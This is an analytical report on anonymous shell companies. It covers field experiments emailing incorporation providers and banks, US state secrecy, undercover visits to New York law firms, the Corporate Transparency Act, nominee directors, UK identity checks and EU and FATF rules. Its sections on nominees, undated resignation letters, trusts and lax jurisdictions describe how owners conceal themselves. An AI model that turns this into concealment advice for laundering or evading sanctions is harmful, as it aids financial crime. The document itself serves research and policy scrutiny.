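The 2012 ranking of countries lists American law firms and incorporation services separately. The law firms rank just above Hong Kong, in the better third of the list. The incorporation services rank second from the bottom, and only Kenya's providers were more likely to sell an anonymous company. A foreigner looking for a shell company would probably start with businesses that advertise them, so the incorporation services' rank is the better guide to what he would find. The law firms rank well mostly because they often did not reply, not because their checks were strict. Hardly any American firm of either kind asked for certified documents.

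Sinn (2014), in an article about the team's book in *The Buck Stops Here*, reports that the researchers needed about a dozen approaches and less than three hours to find an anonymous company in the United States, and more than twice the time and effort in tax havens. The first figure agrees with the 10.9 approaches in the 2012 report. Sinn writes that the researchers could "seal the deal", but they bought nothing, so the three hours cover only the time to get an offer. Findley told her that forming such a company was "as easy as ever" despite the extra attention after the attacks of 11 September 2001. No one had run a comparable experiment before 2001, so this was an impression rather than a measured trend.

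### Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada

The 2012 report also ranks the states by how many approaches a customer would need to make to get an offer of an anonymous shell company. Providers in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the most likely to make such an offer, and Sinn adds Montana to that list. Findley and colleagues found the first three states especially worrying because providers there are the most likely to sell to foreigners.

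In eleven states, no provider made a non-compliant offer. This is weak evidence that their firms are strict, because a state's position depends on its reply rate as well as on what its firms say when they reply. Suppose that in two states 40 per cent of replies come from firms that ask for no identification. If half the approaches get a reply in one state and a tenth in the other, a customer would need an average of five approaches to get such an offer in the first and 25 in the second. The second state would look as strict as the average tax haven, although its firms treat the customers they answer the same way as firms in the first. The researchers give Utah as an example of a state that did well because its firms mostly refused or did not reply.

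Some of the eleven clean state records are probably also due to luck, because some states received few approaches. The ranking of countries left out any that received fewer than 25, but the ranking of states included every state. A state with the average American rate that received only ten approaches would have a 38 per cent chance of a clean record.

The positions of Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada are easier to trust, because a low count requires firms to have replied and made offers. But they don't show that those states' laws made firms careless, and no American state had the kind of licensing system that the researchers credit for the good results offshore. The type of firm is a likelier explanation, because states that attract companies from outside also attract incorporation services that sell to outsiders, and those firms were the most likely to reply and the least likely to ask for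 documents.

The ranking classifies providers by the state where they work, but a provider in one state can form a company in another. A customer who couldn't get a company from Utah's firms could buy a Utah company from a provider in another state, and a lawyer in a state with a good compliance record could register a client's company in Delaware.

### Why states collect no owner data

Founders can register a company in any state, wherever they live or the business operates. The state earns a filing fee and usually a yearly charge, so a small state can raise a lot of money by attracting companies that will never do business there. Delaware has long relied on this income for a large part of its budget. Firms also choose Delaware for its specialised business court and well-developed company law, not just for secrecy.

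The Tax Justice Network's *How the U.S.A. became a secrecy jurisdiction* attributes the tolerance of anonymous shells in Delaware and Nevada to "a race to the bottom between individual states" on disclosure. A state that asked for owners' names would lose some customers to a state that didn't, and it would gain little, since the victims of a fraud run through one of its companies usually live elsewhere. Nevada's Secretary of State once advertised on its website that the state had no agreement to share information with the Internal Revenue Service. Sharman formed his Nevada company in this market, and nobody verified the owner's identity.

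The argument better explains why no state was the first to require more information than why particular states did worst, because nearly all of them collected equally little. *Lowering the Bar* (2016), a report by the anti-corruption campaign group Global Witness, notes that in some states a person needs less identification to open a company than to get a library card.

Demand for privacy also comes from people with nothing criminal to hide. Moon describes a building in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that is the legal home of more than two thousand companies. Some belong to small family businesses that want limited liability and others to notorious kleptocrats. He quotes a lawyer specialising in anonymous limited liability companies who said the firm's sales of them were growing at triple-digit rates. A seller has an interest in reporting growth, but the claim suggests a market well beyond crime. Moon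 calls the benefit "identity shielding", meaning that people can invest in a business without having to tell the public, and argues that it encourages them to take risks with their money. A state could offer this and still record the owner's name for the police, but at the time of the experiment states generally offered the privacy without keeping that record.

The gap matters abroad because so many companies are formed in the United States. According to Global Witness, the country has ten times as many companies as all the world's tax havens combined, and the World Bank's review of corruption cases found that corrupt officials incorporated there more than anywhere else. Part of that popularity must reflect size, since officials who chose countries at random in proportion to their number of companies would still choose the United States far more often than any other.

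### Thirteen law firms in New York

Global Witness ran its own test, sending an investigator to 13 law firms in New York City. He posed as an adviser to an African minister of mines and secretly filmed the meetings. He said the minister had received millions of dollars from companies that wanted mining rights, and now wanted to buy a Manhattan townhouse, and perhaps a private jet and a yacht, without his name appearing. The investigator used phrases such as "grey money" and "facilitation payments", and in two meetings he said outright that the money came from bribes.

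Lawyers at 12 of the 13 firms suggested using anonymous companies or trusts to hold the property, and those at 11 recommended American companies. One of these lawyers preferred Delaware to New York because it would "not be as observant" of what the company did, an example of how competition between states is presented to customers. Two firms said they could not help, one during the meeting and the other by email afterwards. No firm took the investigator on as a client. *Group goes undercover at 13 law firms to show how US laws*, in the American Bar Association's magazine, ABA Journal, counts individual lawyers and reports that 15 of the 16 offered advice.

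Some lawyers also discussed how to bring the money into the country, and two suggested using their firm's own account. American banks must check their customers, but when money passes through a law firm's account, the bank's customer is the firm, and the bank need not check whose money it is. Lawyers had no equivalent duty to check their clients. They could not knowingly help a client break the law, but the bar association's guidance on detecting money laundering was voluntary.

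These results are hard to compare with those of the email experiment, which counted offers to provide a company, because no New York firm had agreed to form one. The summary of the Global Witness report says that some lawyers mentioned that further checks would be needed, while the main text says that every lawyer who made suggestions did. If the main text is right, many of the 12 firms might have asked for a passport before accepting the minister as a client. The meetings show that lawyers would explain the options to a suspicious stranger, but not whether they would have sold him a company.

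Lawyers and ethics experts disagreed about whether that was wrong. One of the lawyers on film was then president of the American Bar Association. He and a colleague had told the investigator that they would need to be sure no crimes had been committed. Their expert, Stephen Gillers of New York University, argued that a first meeting is not ordinarily the place to voice suspicions, and that it is not unethical to explain how people own homes through companies. Two other professors, whom Global Witness consulted, agreed that these two had broken no rule, but thought three other lawyers had fallen short by volunteering ways to structure the deal with little effort to find out whether it was lawful. The professors acknowledged that the rules were ambiguous and said they knew of no case applying them to such a meeting.

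The 13 firms were also not a random sample. ABA Journal reports that the investigators chose the association's president because of his office. With so few firms, 12 out of 13 is weak evidence about American lawyers in general. Still, the visits suggest that firms that would ignore an emailed request may be quite willing to talk to a well-dressed visitor with tens of millions to spend, so law firms' low reply rate in the experiment is poor evidence of caution.

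In March 2016, New York's attorney general and the Manhattan district attorney joined a member of Congress in calling for an end to the abuse of secret companies (Global Witness, *New York law enforcement joins call for Congress to end abuse*, 2016). Since 2008, members of both parties had backed bills to make companies declare their owners to the government when they formed. The Justice and Treasury departments had offered states $40 million of recovered criminal money to update their registers. The bills stalled because of organised opposition, notably from the bar association and the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run most of those registers.

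### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto. The Act created a federal register without changing the state registers. Most corporations and limited liability companies would have to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau. A beneficial owner was anyone who exercised substantial control over the company or held at least 25 per cent of it. The report had to give each owner's name, date of birth and address, and the number of an identity document such as a passport.

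The Act exempted 23 kinds of organisation, including banks, listed companies, and businesses with more than 20 full-time American employees, over $5 million in sales and an American office. It was aimed at companies such as shells with no staff. Police could search the register, and banks could do so with the customer's consent, but the public could not, which addressed much of Moon's worry about stalkers and prejudiced customers.

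FinCEN began accepting reports on 1 January 2024 and expected about 32 million existing companies to file. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled that Congress lacked the power to require the reports, though his order protected only the plaintiffs. That December, a judge in Texas blocked the Act across the country. The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order in January 2025, but another order kept the filing deadline on hold until February.

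On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or companies. Later that month FinCEN issued an interim rule that narrowed the definition of a reporting company to companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state. These companies do not have to name owners who are Americans. The Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States by using its power under the Act to exempt classes of company whose reports would not serve the public interest.

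In December 2025 the federal appeals court in Atlanta reversed the Alabama ruling and held the Act constitutional. The decision did not bring the reports back, because since March 2025 a Treasury rule has exempted all but a small fraction of the businesses Congress meant to cover. The Act remains in the code, and *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law paper about identifying AI agents, cites it as an existing requirement for certain businesses to report their owners. A later Treasury could withdraw the exemption without a new vote in Congress.

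Most of the experiment's emails to American firms asked for a new company, and nearly all the invented consultants were foreigners. The exemption covers this kind of request. A company that a foreigner forms in Wyoming or Delaware does not have to report because it is formed in the United States, so its owner remains unnamed. An existing foreign company that registers in the same state has to report, but a person seeking secrecy can avoid this by forming a new company there instead.

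### New York's own law

New York passed its own version, the LLC Transparency Act, in December 2023. It required limited liability companies formed or doing business in the state to report their beneficial owners to the state government. The governor agreed to sign it after lawmakers accepted that the register would not be public.

New York's law took its definitions from the federal one, so when the Treasury narrowed the federal definition of a reporting company, the state's narrowed too. In 2025 the legislature passed a bill to write the definitions into the state law, which would have restored the reporting duty for American companies, but Governor Hochul vetoed it in December. The unamended law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applied only to limited liability companies formed outside the United States and authorised to do business in New York.

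Even with the wider definition, a person could have avoided New York's register by forming a company in a state with no such law, as long as the company did not do business in New York. The law would have been most useful for companies that had to operate there, such as those holding rental property in Manhattan.

### What sellers must ask

None of these laws dealt with the conduct the experiment measured. The Corporate Transparency Act placed its duty on the company and its owners, so providers could still sell companies without seeing a passport. Global Witness had recommended both a register of owners and compulsory checks by the lawyers, accountants and others who set companies up. Congress came closest to requiring such checks in 2022, when the House of Representatives approved the ENABLERS Act as part of another defence bill. The act would have extended anti-money-laundering duties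 to people who form companies for clients, but the final bill left it out.

A federal register could have partly made up for providers that asked nothing, since honest owners would still have been on file. But an owner could have reported a false name, and FinCEN did not check each report against the documents behind it.

It is still possible, as it was in 2010–2012, to form a company in the United States without anyone identifying its owner. Ordinary incorporation services have no general federal duty to identify their clients, most states do not record beneficial owners, and the Treasury's 2025 rule exempts companies formed in the country from reporting their owners to FinCEN. In the experiments, mentioning the tax authority made some American firms drop the customer but led hardly any to ask who he was, and no reform since has required them to ask.

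The main change since Global Witness made its visits has been at the banks. American banks did not then have to identify the beneficial owners of all their corporate clients, but since 2018 a Treasury rule has required them to do so for most companies that open an account. If the bank identified the owner properly, investigators can look for a name in its records, but there is no such record for a shell company without an American account.

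## Did anything improve? The 2020–2021 repeat and the nominee study

In 2020 and 2021 the Global Shell Games team repeated its experiment. Anonymous companies were about as easy to get as they had been ten years earlier, and possibly a little easier, although many governments had since tightened their ownership laws. A World Bank study based on largely the same emails found that providers often offer a nominee without being asked. A nominee can hide the real owner from a register that records whatever a company declares. The researchers sent their emails before Britain began checking the identity of directors and owners and before the FATF wrote rules on nominees.

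### The same request, ten years later

Findley and colleagues report the repeat in the 2022 paper that also tabulates the first round. They followed the original design closely and had sent slightly over 5,400 requests for a company by October 2021. Their new search had found more than 6,000 providers, but they reserved many of these for a parallel experiment on bank accounts. They planned to send each provider at least three emails instead of two, so the 5,400 requests probably reached no more than about 1,800 firms, fewer than half as many as in the first round.

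| Outcome, % of approaches | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Refusal | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Compliant | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Partially compliant | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Non-compliant | 8.7 | 10 |
| Dodgy Shopping Count | 11 | 10 |

The second-round percentages add up to 101.1, which is too much for rounding alone, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.

Offers of an anonymous company rose by just over one percentage point, but demands for certified documents fell by about two-fifths, and refusals rose. About 40 per cent of firms willing to sell asked for no identity document, up from 30 per cent in the first round.

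A rise in anonymous offers this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred experiments, according to a simple test. But that test treats every email as independent, and each firm received several. If every firm gave the same answer each time, the probability would be closer to one in ten. The changes in refusals and in demands for certified documents are too large to be due to chance under either assumption, but they could still come from a different mix of firms.

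### Why the authors stop at "no improvement"

Findley and colleagues write that the difference in the Dodgy Shopping Count may be too small to support strong conclusions. They claim only that it is hard to argue that beneficial ownership rules had become more effective.

They are cautious mostly because the two rounds may have emailed different kinds of firms. The second search was more rigorous and may have found more firms that serve only domestic clients and never answer foreigners. Some providers had also closed, notably Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian firm whose files leaked in 2016, and others had opened. A firm-by-firm comparison would avoid this problem, but the paper gives only worldwide totals for the second round, so it can't show whether offshore centres kept their lead, or whether one group of countries got worse while another improved.

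The timing of the two rounds also limits the conclusion. The RIFF data on national laws show a burst of beneficial-ownership reform between them, in 2012–13, when the FATF was updating its standards. The authors offer this as a crude before-and-after comparison and call it "guess-work", since RIFF stops in 2015. They add that offshore centres had carried out much of their reform before 2010, so the first round may have come too late to capture the period when rules changed behaviour most.

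### Totals that disagree

The paper also pools the company requests with the bank approaches, but its text and table give different results. The text reports 18,710 approaches, of which 821 (4 per cent) were non-compliant and 2,121 (11 per cent) compliant. The table gives 7.3 per cent non-compliant and 9.7 per cent compliant or partially compliant. The counts in the text also add up to 18,773, which is 63 more than the stated total.

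The World Bank study *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) suggests that the table is more accurate. It analysed 20,079 emails from the two experiments, of which 1,454 (7.2 per cent) led to a non-compliant reply and 1,919 (9.6 per cent) to a compliant one. Both shares are close to the table's. The conflict doesn't affect the comparison between rounds, which uses only the requests for a company.

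The overlap also makes the nominee study a second analysis of mostly the same correspondence. It covers about 1,400 more emails than the other paper, and neither publication explains the difference.

An increase in the share of American firms does not explain the fall in demands for certified documents, unless the company requests went to a very different mix of countries from the bank approaches. American firms almost never made such demands in the first round, so a larger American share in the second would have lowered the average. But they gave only 159 of the 3,373 replies from willing sellers in the pooled data, or under one in twenty, compared with about one in six in the first round.

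### Renting a name

Nielson and Sharman searched the correspondence for offers of nominees. They stress that most nominee arrangements are probably lawful. Some countries require a locally resident director, so a foreign owner has to find one. Directors of a company that only holds a patent or a building have little to do, so one person can reasonably act for many such companies.

The abuse starts when the nominee's only job is to keep the owner's name off the records. One provider told the researchers that the service was "basically renting another person's name". Mossack Fonseca listed one employee as director of tens of thousands of companies. It paid her $6,000 a year and charged clients $150 a year for a nominee director. The client typically keeps control through a private power of attorney to act for the company and a resignation letter that the nominee has signed but not dated.

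Owners also take a risk, because the law gives a nominee a director's full powers. After the former Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos died, the people holding his stolen assets in Switzerland apparently kept many of them against his family's wishes. Nielson and Sharman describe this as a trade-off between secrecy and control.

A few providers went further and offered a "nominee beneficial owner", although the beneficial owner is by definition the real one. A firm in Vanuatu quoted US$2,800 plus a percentage of the account's turnover for someone to pose as the owner to a bank, but it still wanted the real owner's documents. Another provider offered a man a ready-made company and bank account in nominees' names without asking for proof of identity. His name differed by one initial from a name on the US Magnitsky sanctions list, which covers corruption and human-rights abuse.

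### Fourteen per cent

The study's main finding is that providers offered a nominee without being asked in 14 per cent of active responses. The emails never mentioned nominees, but the customers typically wanted confidentiality, so providers had some reason to suggest one.

The percentage comes from 473 mentions divided by 3,373 replies from firms willing to do business. The 473 include 75 from firms that refused the customer, although the authors themselves say that a refusal effectively withholds the service. Without those, 398 replies, or 11.8 per cent, offered a nominee. The breakdown by type of reply is more informative:

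| Reply | Replies | Mentioned a nominee | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for photo identity or a personal visit | 1,919 | 287 | 15.0% |
| Asked for neither | 1,454 | 111 | 7.6% |
| Refused the customer | 2,871 | 75 | 2.6% |

Providers that checked identity were twice as likely to mention a nominee as those that did not. Most nominee sellers would therefore have had the owner's passport on file for the police while keeping the owner's name from the public. Nielson and Sharman find this somewhat encouraging, and think such firms would have been much less likely to check twenty years earlier. Their view is compatible with the second round of Global Shell Games, despite the apparent conflict, because it covers a longer period and concerns only the minority of firms that mention nominees.

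The 14 per cent figure also mixes nominees offered for secrecy with directors required by law. The keyword search counted "local director" and "resident director" as nominee services, and roughly a quarter of the mentions used only those terms. The highest rates were in Singapore, with 43 of 60 replies, and Australia, with 20 of 28. Both countries require a resident director, so a provider there may have been explaining the law. In Cyprus 43 of 89 replies mentioned a nominee, in Britain 6 of 46 and in the United States 7 of 159. But the count would miss firms that sell nominees and mention them only when asked, so 14 per cent could be too high or too low an estimate of the share of firms that sell them.

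Power of attorney came up in another 15 per cent of active responses, but rarely in the same email as a nominee. It was most common in eastern European countries such as Serbia, Estonia and Poland, where providers presented it as a formality for foreign clients.

Random assignment also made it possible to test whether a customer's profile affected nominee offers. Some customers said that the owner would not reveal his identity, others came from places associated with corruption or terrorism, and others had names resembling those on the sanctions list. None of these groups received significantly more or fewer nominee offers than the harmless customers. Of twelve comparisons, including those for power of attorney, only one was significant at the 5 per cent level, and it lost significance under a different list of low-risk countries. Providers seem to offer nominees as part of a standard package,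 regardless of the customer.

### Registers that believe what they are told

The main reform between the two rounds was the register of beneficial owners. By April 2020, 81 jurisdictions had laws requiring companies to report their owners to an authority. Findley and colleagues suspect that these registers did little because, in the versions they describe, nobody had to prove an entry was true. The British register, for example, included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX.

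The researchers acknowledge that their experiment could not have detected a benefit from ownership registers. A country's score improves only when providers ask for identity documents, so it would stay the same even if every owner registered honestly. The researchers leave open whether the fault lies in the research design, the registers, or both.

A nominee is harder to detect in a register than an obviously false name, because the entry looks genuine. In August 2020 a store of ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. A British shell company, Savaro Limited, had been the intermediary in its purchase. The British register listed a woman in Cyprus as Savaro's owner, and OpenCorporates, a company database, linked her to at least 159 companies. In January 2021 she confirmed to journalists that she was standing in for the real owner. British law already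 required the register to name that person, but enforcement was weak and she was outside the country.

Nielson and Sharman also found that countries with registers accounted for 56 per cent of nominee offers but only 42 per cent of the emails. Registers may have created demand for nominees, or governments of countries with many nominees may have been more willing to set up registers. A gap would also appear if firms in those countries replied more often, because the calculation includes unanswered emails.

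New Zealand tried regulating directors instead. After the Bangkok arms case and other scandals, a 2014 reform required every company to have a resident director. It also brought providers under anti-money-laundering supervision, and the government set up a 17-member team to check them. When the authors formed a company there in 2018, no local provider would act as nominee, because of the liability involved. They write that criminal use of New Zealand companies "seems to have fallen significantly", though the evidence is only their impression and one purchase. Australia also requires a resident director, but providers there routinely offered to supply one, which suggests that New Zealand's liability and inspections mattered more than the residence rule.

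### Britain starts checking names

Companies House, which runs Britain's company register, opened a voluntary identity check in April 2025 under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The check became compulsory on 18 November 2025 for new directors and new "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners. Existing ones had to complete it during the following year. People prove their identity through a free government service or a supervised agent, such as an accountant, and receive a personal code to attach to each role.

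Progress was slow at first. By the end of June 2026, 55 per cent of directors but only 42 per cent of people with significant control had confirmed their identity, according to Companies House figures reported in August by the accountancy firm PKF Francis Clark (2026). ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual confirmation statement by 11 November. Another 11.4 per cent were on a path towards compliance or enforcement. Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, about 83 per cent of those on the register. Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* notes that these are roles, so one person with five directorships counts five times.

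The 88.1 per cent figure is a better measure of directors than of owners. A company cannot file its statement until all its directors have verified their identities, but owners supply their codes separately, some on a different date. Owners matter more for hidden ownership, and they were the slower group in June.

Companies House also reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and 2,700 suspicious incorporations stopped. It attributes the blocked incorporations to better detection, so the identity check alone does not explain them. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) describes a surge in changes to the register around the start date. In the week before that date, companies filed 62 per cent more changes to people with significant control than in the same week of 2024. Some owners were probably correcting old entries, but the count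 would also include any who replaced themselves with fronts.

Penalties have been small. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* reports fines of £80 to £307 for the first three convictions, in September 2026. One of the three had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague act as a director.

### Real people as fronts

An identity check can show that the person named exists, but not that they are in charge of the company. Tax Policy Associates predicted in *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) that fraudsters who could no longer invent directors would recruit more real ones, often through Facebook. When the checks became compulsory, the fraud specialist Graham Barrow said that significantly more British people were already fronting foreign-controlled companies, some for £500, according to Biometric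 Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live*. This is one expert's observation, with no count to support it, but Companies House also lists front directors among the common abuses.

Official records list a nominee director exactly like any other, according to *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services*, guidance from the British tax authority, HMRC. Trusts can hide an owner too. Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* describes a company that declared one woman as its controller from 2018 until reporters asked about her in December 2025. The company then reported that a trust had owned it all along, and it is still unclear who ultimately benefits.

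Even so, the check makes hiding harder. Police can question a verified front, who may know who paid, but they could not question an invented name such as Mr XXXXXX. The benefit is smaller when the front lives abroad, as in the Beirut case.

By the end of the first year, Companies House had put off identity checks on companies that serve as directors, officers of companies that control other companies, limited partnerships, and people who file documents, including the formation agents that the experiments tested. The government plans to let only supervised agents file for clients, but Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan* reports that identity checks for people filing on a company's behalf will start no earlier than November 2027.

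Companies House also has to protect the details it has verified. A software update in October 2025 let users view and change other companies' details, and the flaw became known only in March 2026, as City AM's *Companies House disciplined over 100 staff for compliance breaches* reports.

### Who may look

Debate in the European Union has focused more on who can see ownership information than on how to verify it. A 2015 directive required member states to set up central registers of beneficial owners, and a 2018 amendment opened the registers for companies to the public. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the public-access rule in two cases from Luxembourg. It held that public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection and went further than was necessary to fight money laundering. Several governments closed their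 registers to the public soon afterwards.

The ruling did not affect police access, and the court accepted that journalists and civil-society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. A 2024 directive built on this by giving such groups a right of access. It also requires registers to verify the information that companies submit. Member states had until July 2026 to adopt the access rules and have until July 2027 for most of the rest.

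This protects the honest owners whom Moon describes, such as a trader hiding from a stalker. It may also make nominees harder to catch. Journalists examining Savaro could start from an open register, where anyone could see the Cypriot woman's name, but a police officer with a single case may never look up a nominee's other companies.

### The FATF writes nominees into the rule

Nielson and Sharman also describe the rules on nominees that the FATF added to Recommendation 24 in March 2022. Countries must do one of three things: require nominees to disclose their status and the person they act for, and make that status public; license professional nominees and require them to tell the authorities who they act for; or ban nominees. The revision defines a nominee for the first time and states that holding shares as a nominee never makes someone the beneficial owner.

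The revision prohibits new bearer shares and requires countries to convert or immobilise existing ones. Countries must also assess the risks of foreign companies with a sufficient link to them, such as a continuing relationship with a local provider. Nielson and Sharman consider this overdue, because evaluators had looked at one country at a time while shell structures usually spanned several. The 2018 evaluation of Britain judged the risk from nominee shareholders "largely mitigated", but they think this judgement considered only domestic nominees. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* reports that the same evaluation criticised the unverified register, and predicts that the register will be a focus of the next one in 2027.

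The effect of the new wording depends on national law and inspection, and the United States has since exempted its own companies from reporting their owners.

The second round of Global Shell Games and the nominee study cannot show whether any of these reforms worked, because the researchers had sent their emails by 2021. The British results published in 2026 don't show it either, because they count verified roles, corrected entries and convictions, not what a formation agent asks a stranger who wants a company. Sending the same emails to British providers again, and to firms in countries that made no change for comparison, would give a more direct answer.

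## The bank experiment: can a shell company get an account?

A bank is supposed to find out who owns a company before it opens an account, even if the provider that formed the company never asked. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking bad?* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2025) reports an experiment testing whether banks do this. The researchers formed roughly a dozen real companies and emailed about 5,000 banks to ask for accounts. More than three-quarters of the emails got no reply. Banks were only slightly warier of companies from countries known for corruption, terrorism or tax evasion than of companies from safe ones, and the amount of business a company claimed made no difference.

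### What a company can do without a bank

A shell company can hold property or shares without a bank account. It can sometimes use someone else's account, which two of the New York lawyers filmed by Global Witness suggested for the minister's money.

A bank account matters most to someone who needs to move money, because large sums of cash are bulky and conspicuous and most cross-border payments go through banks. In *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry*, an early conference draft on the experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020) called untraceable shell companies with bank accounts "perhaps the single most common mechanism" for money laundering, cross-border corruption and tax evasion.

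Earlier evidence about banks was discouraging. The same draft cites a 2011 survey by the British regulator, which found that a third of banks had not established who really owned their corporate accounts, even where the risk of money laundering was very high. The leaked Mossack Fonseca files showed that banks had also ordered 15,600 shell companies from the firm. But the survey covered only one country and the leak only one firm, so neither showed how banks in general treat an unfamiliar company.

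### Twelve companies and 15,563 emails

The 2010–2012 experiment used invented customers, but lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so the researchers used real customers for the bank experiment. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) explain in a second draft of *Behavioral Institutionalism* that one of them owned the companies and that research assistants wrote to the banks under their own names. The assistants truthfully described each company as a consultancy and requested an account that could send and receive international transfers. They also asked what it would cost, how long it would take and which documents the bank required.

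A company's country of registration signalled its risk:

| Risk | Where the researchers formed companies |
|---|---|
| Low (placebo) | Australia, New Zealand |
| Low, large financial centre | United Kingdom |
| Uncertain | Delaware, California |
| Tax evasion | British Virgin Islands, Seychelles |
| Corruption | Papua New Guinea, Bangladesh |
| Terrorist financing | Pakistan |

The Pakistani pair were a trust and a company still awaiting registration after two years, which the assistants disclosed to the banks.

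The researchers also varied the wording by randomly including or leaving out each of five sentences, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. These sentences cited the identity rule, mentioned penalties, appealed to shared norms, named the national central bank as enforcer, or warned that the owner would not reveal who he was. Half the emails contained none of them. To vary the reward, the researchers had the company claim more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million of recent business, figures that matched the owner's research projects. They had also wanted to offer banks a bonus for skipping the identity check, as they had offered providers a premium, but banking law in some countries forbids it.

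Nobody has a full register of providers, but SWIFT, which runs the message network for international transfers, lists the banks connected to it. The list has about 34,000 entries, including subsidiaries and branches. Assistants found email addresses for about 5,000, covering the headquarters and a random sample of branches in each country. Because the banks came from a known list, the overall rates are easier to interpret than those for providers. The researchers emailed each bank three times, at least three months apart, for a total of 15,563 emails. They also asked roughly 7,000 providers, which they call intermediaries, to arrange accounts for the same companies.

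The researchers argue that this design greatly reduces the ethical problem of wasting firms' time, because they sincerely wanted accounts and the banks would earn fees. This is only partly convincing, because a dozen companies could have become customers of only a small fraction of the banks that answered. The banks also did not know they were in a study. The researchers notified FinCEN in March 2018, before sending the main emails.

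### Whose passport?

The researchers first planned to count a bank as compliant only if it asked for certified identity documents and papers proving the company existed. By that standard, perhaps one bank in a thousand complied. They then relaxed the standard so that a bank passed if it asked for an uncertified copy of the beneficial owner's photo ID or for a personal visit. In the 2010–2012 experiment, a provider that asked for the same uncertified copy counted as only partially compliant.

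In another way, the bank test was stricter. The invented consultants had written on their own behalf, so any identity document a provider requested would have been the owner's. In the bank test, an assistant wrote on behalf of someone else's company, so a bank could ask for the wrong person's passport. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify the owner's. The researchers followed up and counted a bank as non-compliant if it still did not ask for the owner's documents.

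A non-compliant bank in this experiment may therefore have a passport copy on file, but the passport could belong to an employee or a nominee. In the first round, the researchers found banks surprisingly keen to identify the director, a role that nominees often fill.

### Replies, refusals and offers

Banks replied to 3,532 of the 15,563 emails, or 22.7 per cent. The researchers had asked every bank a harmless question about international customers beforehand, and roughly 75 per cent had ignored it, so most of the silence in the experiment was probably habitual. They also tried to telephone 95 of the silent banks and reached fewer than a quarter. As with the similar check on providers, the researchers could not use the harmless question to detect banks that avoid all foreign strangers.

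The 2020 draft gives counts for the first round of about 5,000 emails, which drew roughly 1,000 replies. Of the banks that replied, 173 would open an account and asked for the owner's identity document, while 328 would open one without it. About half of the replies were refusals. Only 35 per cent of the banks willing to open an account met the relaxed standard, and about one email in 15 drew a non-compliant offer.

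The researchers later gave the press figures that were much better for the banks. According to a *Guardian* report reproduced in Comsure's *Banks failing to comply with FINACIAL CRIME LAWS inc Sanctions lists* (2022), one bank in 30 was non-compliant, or one in ten of those that replied. The repeated follow-up may explain part of the difference, since some banks would have asked for the owner's passport when pressed. The safest estimate of the rate is between one in 15 and one in 30.

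Offshore banks answered about 30 per cent of the first-round emails, while banks in OECD and developing countries answered about 18 per cent. Banks in OECD countries refused more often and complied less often than the others. Those in developing countries made the most non-compliant offers. Offshore providers also answered foreigners most often, but the bank results come from one round, and the researchers called them preliminary.

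### What a risky company changed

The 2021 draft reports which versions differed from the placebo by more than chance would explain:

| Version | Banks | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism risk | More silence and refusals; fewer compliant and non-compliant offers | More silence |
| Owner demands secrecy | More refusals; fewer compliant and non-compliant offers; slightly more silence | More silence; slightly more refusals; fewer non-compliant offers |
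| Corruption risk | More silence | Fewer non-compliant offers |
| Offshore company | More silence; fewer compliant offers | No clear effect |
| Identity rule cited | No clear effect | Fewer non-compliant offers |
| Larger turnover | No clear effect | Not reported |

Banks reacted most to the two most alarming versions, usually by turning the customer away. The researchers describe this as a binary choice between accepting and refusing. Although the risk-based approach calls for more proof from risky customers, no version led banks to demand the owner's documents more often. Banks demanded these documents less often for offshore companies, by around 10 per cent in the first round, and the researchers had no convincing explanation.

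The lower reply rate is a poor measure of caution, because banks replied significantly less often to companies from every country outside the placebo group. That included the United Kingdom, although the researchers had predicted that banks would treat a British company the same as an Australian one. Each category also contained only one or two companies, each with its own name, so some of the difference between countries could come from the particular companies.

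The sample was large enough to detect small effects. The researchers expected to find a standardised difference of 0.05, meaning a twentieth of a standard deviation, which for a reply rate of 22.7 per cent is

0.05 × √(0.227 × 0.773) ≈ 0.021

or about two percentage points. A larger effect on replies would probably have shown up. But non-compliant offers were rare, and a small effect on a rare outcome can be large in proportion. If terrorism risk had cut them from 3.3 to 2.3 per cent of approaches, the difference would be only one percentage point, yet a terrorist would have to write to 43 banks instead of 30 to get one.

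### From "remarkably insensitive" to "moderately responsive"

In the 2021 draft, Findley and colleagues called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk" and wrote that, as a rule, banks do not assess it when they grant or withhold accounts. In the published abstract, which also appears in *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe banks as "moderately responsive to risk – though not reward", with small effects. They claim only "suggestive support" for the theory that the draft had presented as the explanation.

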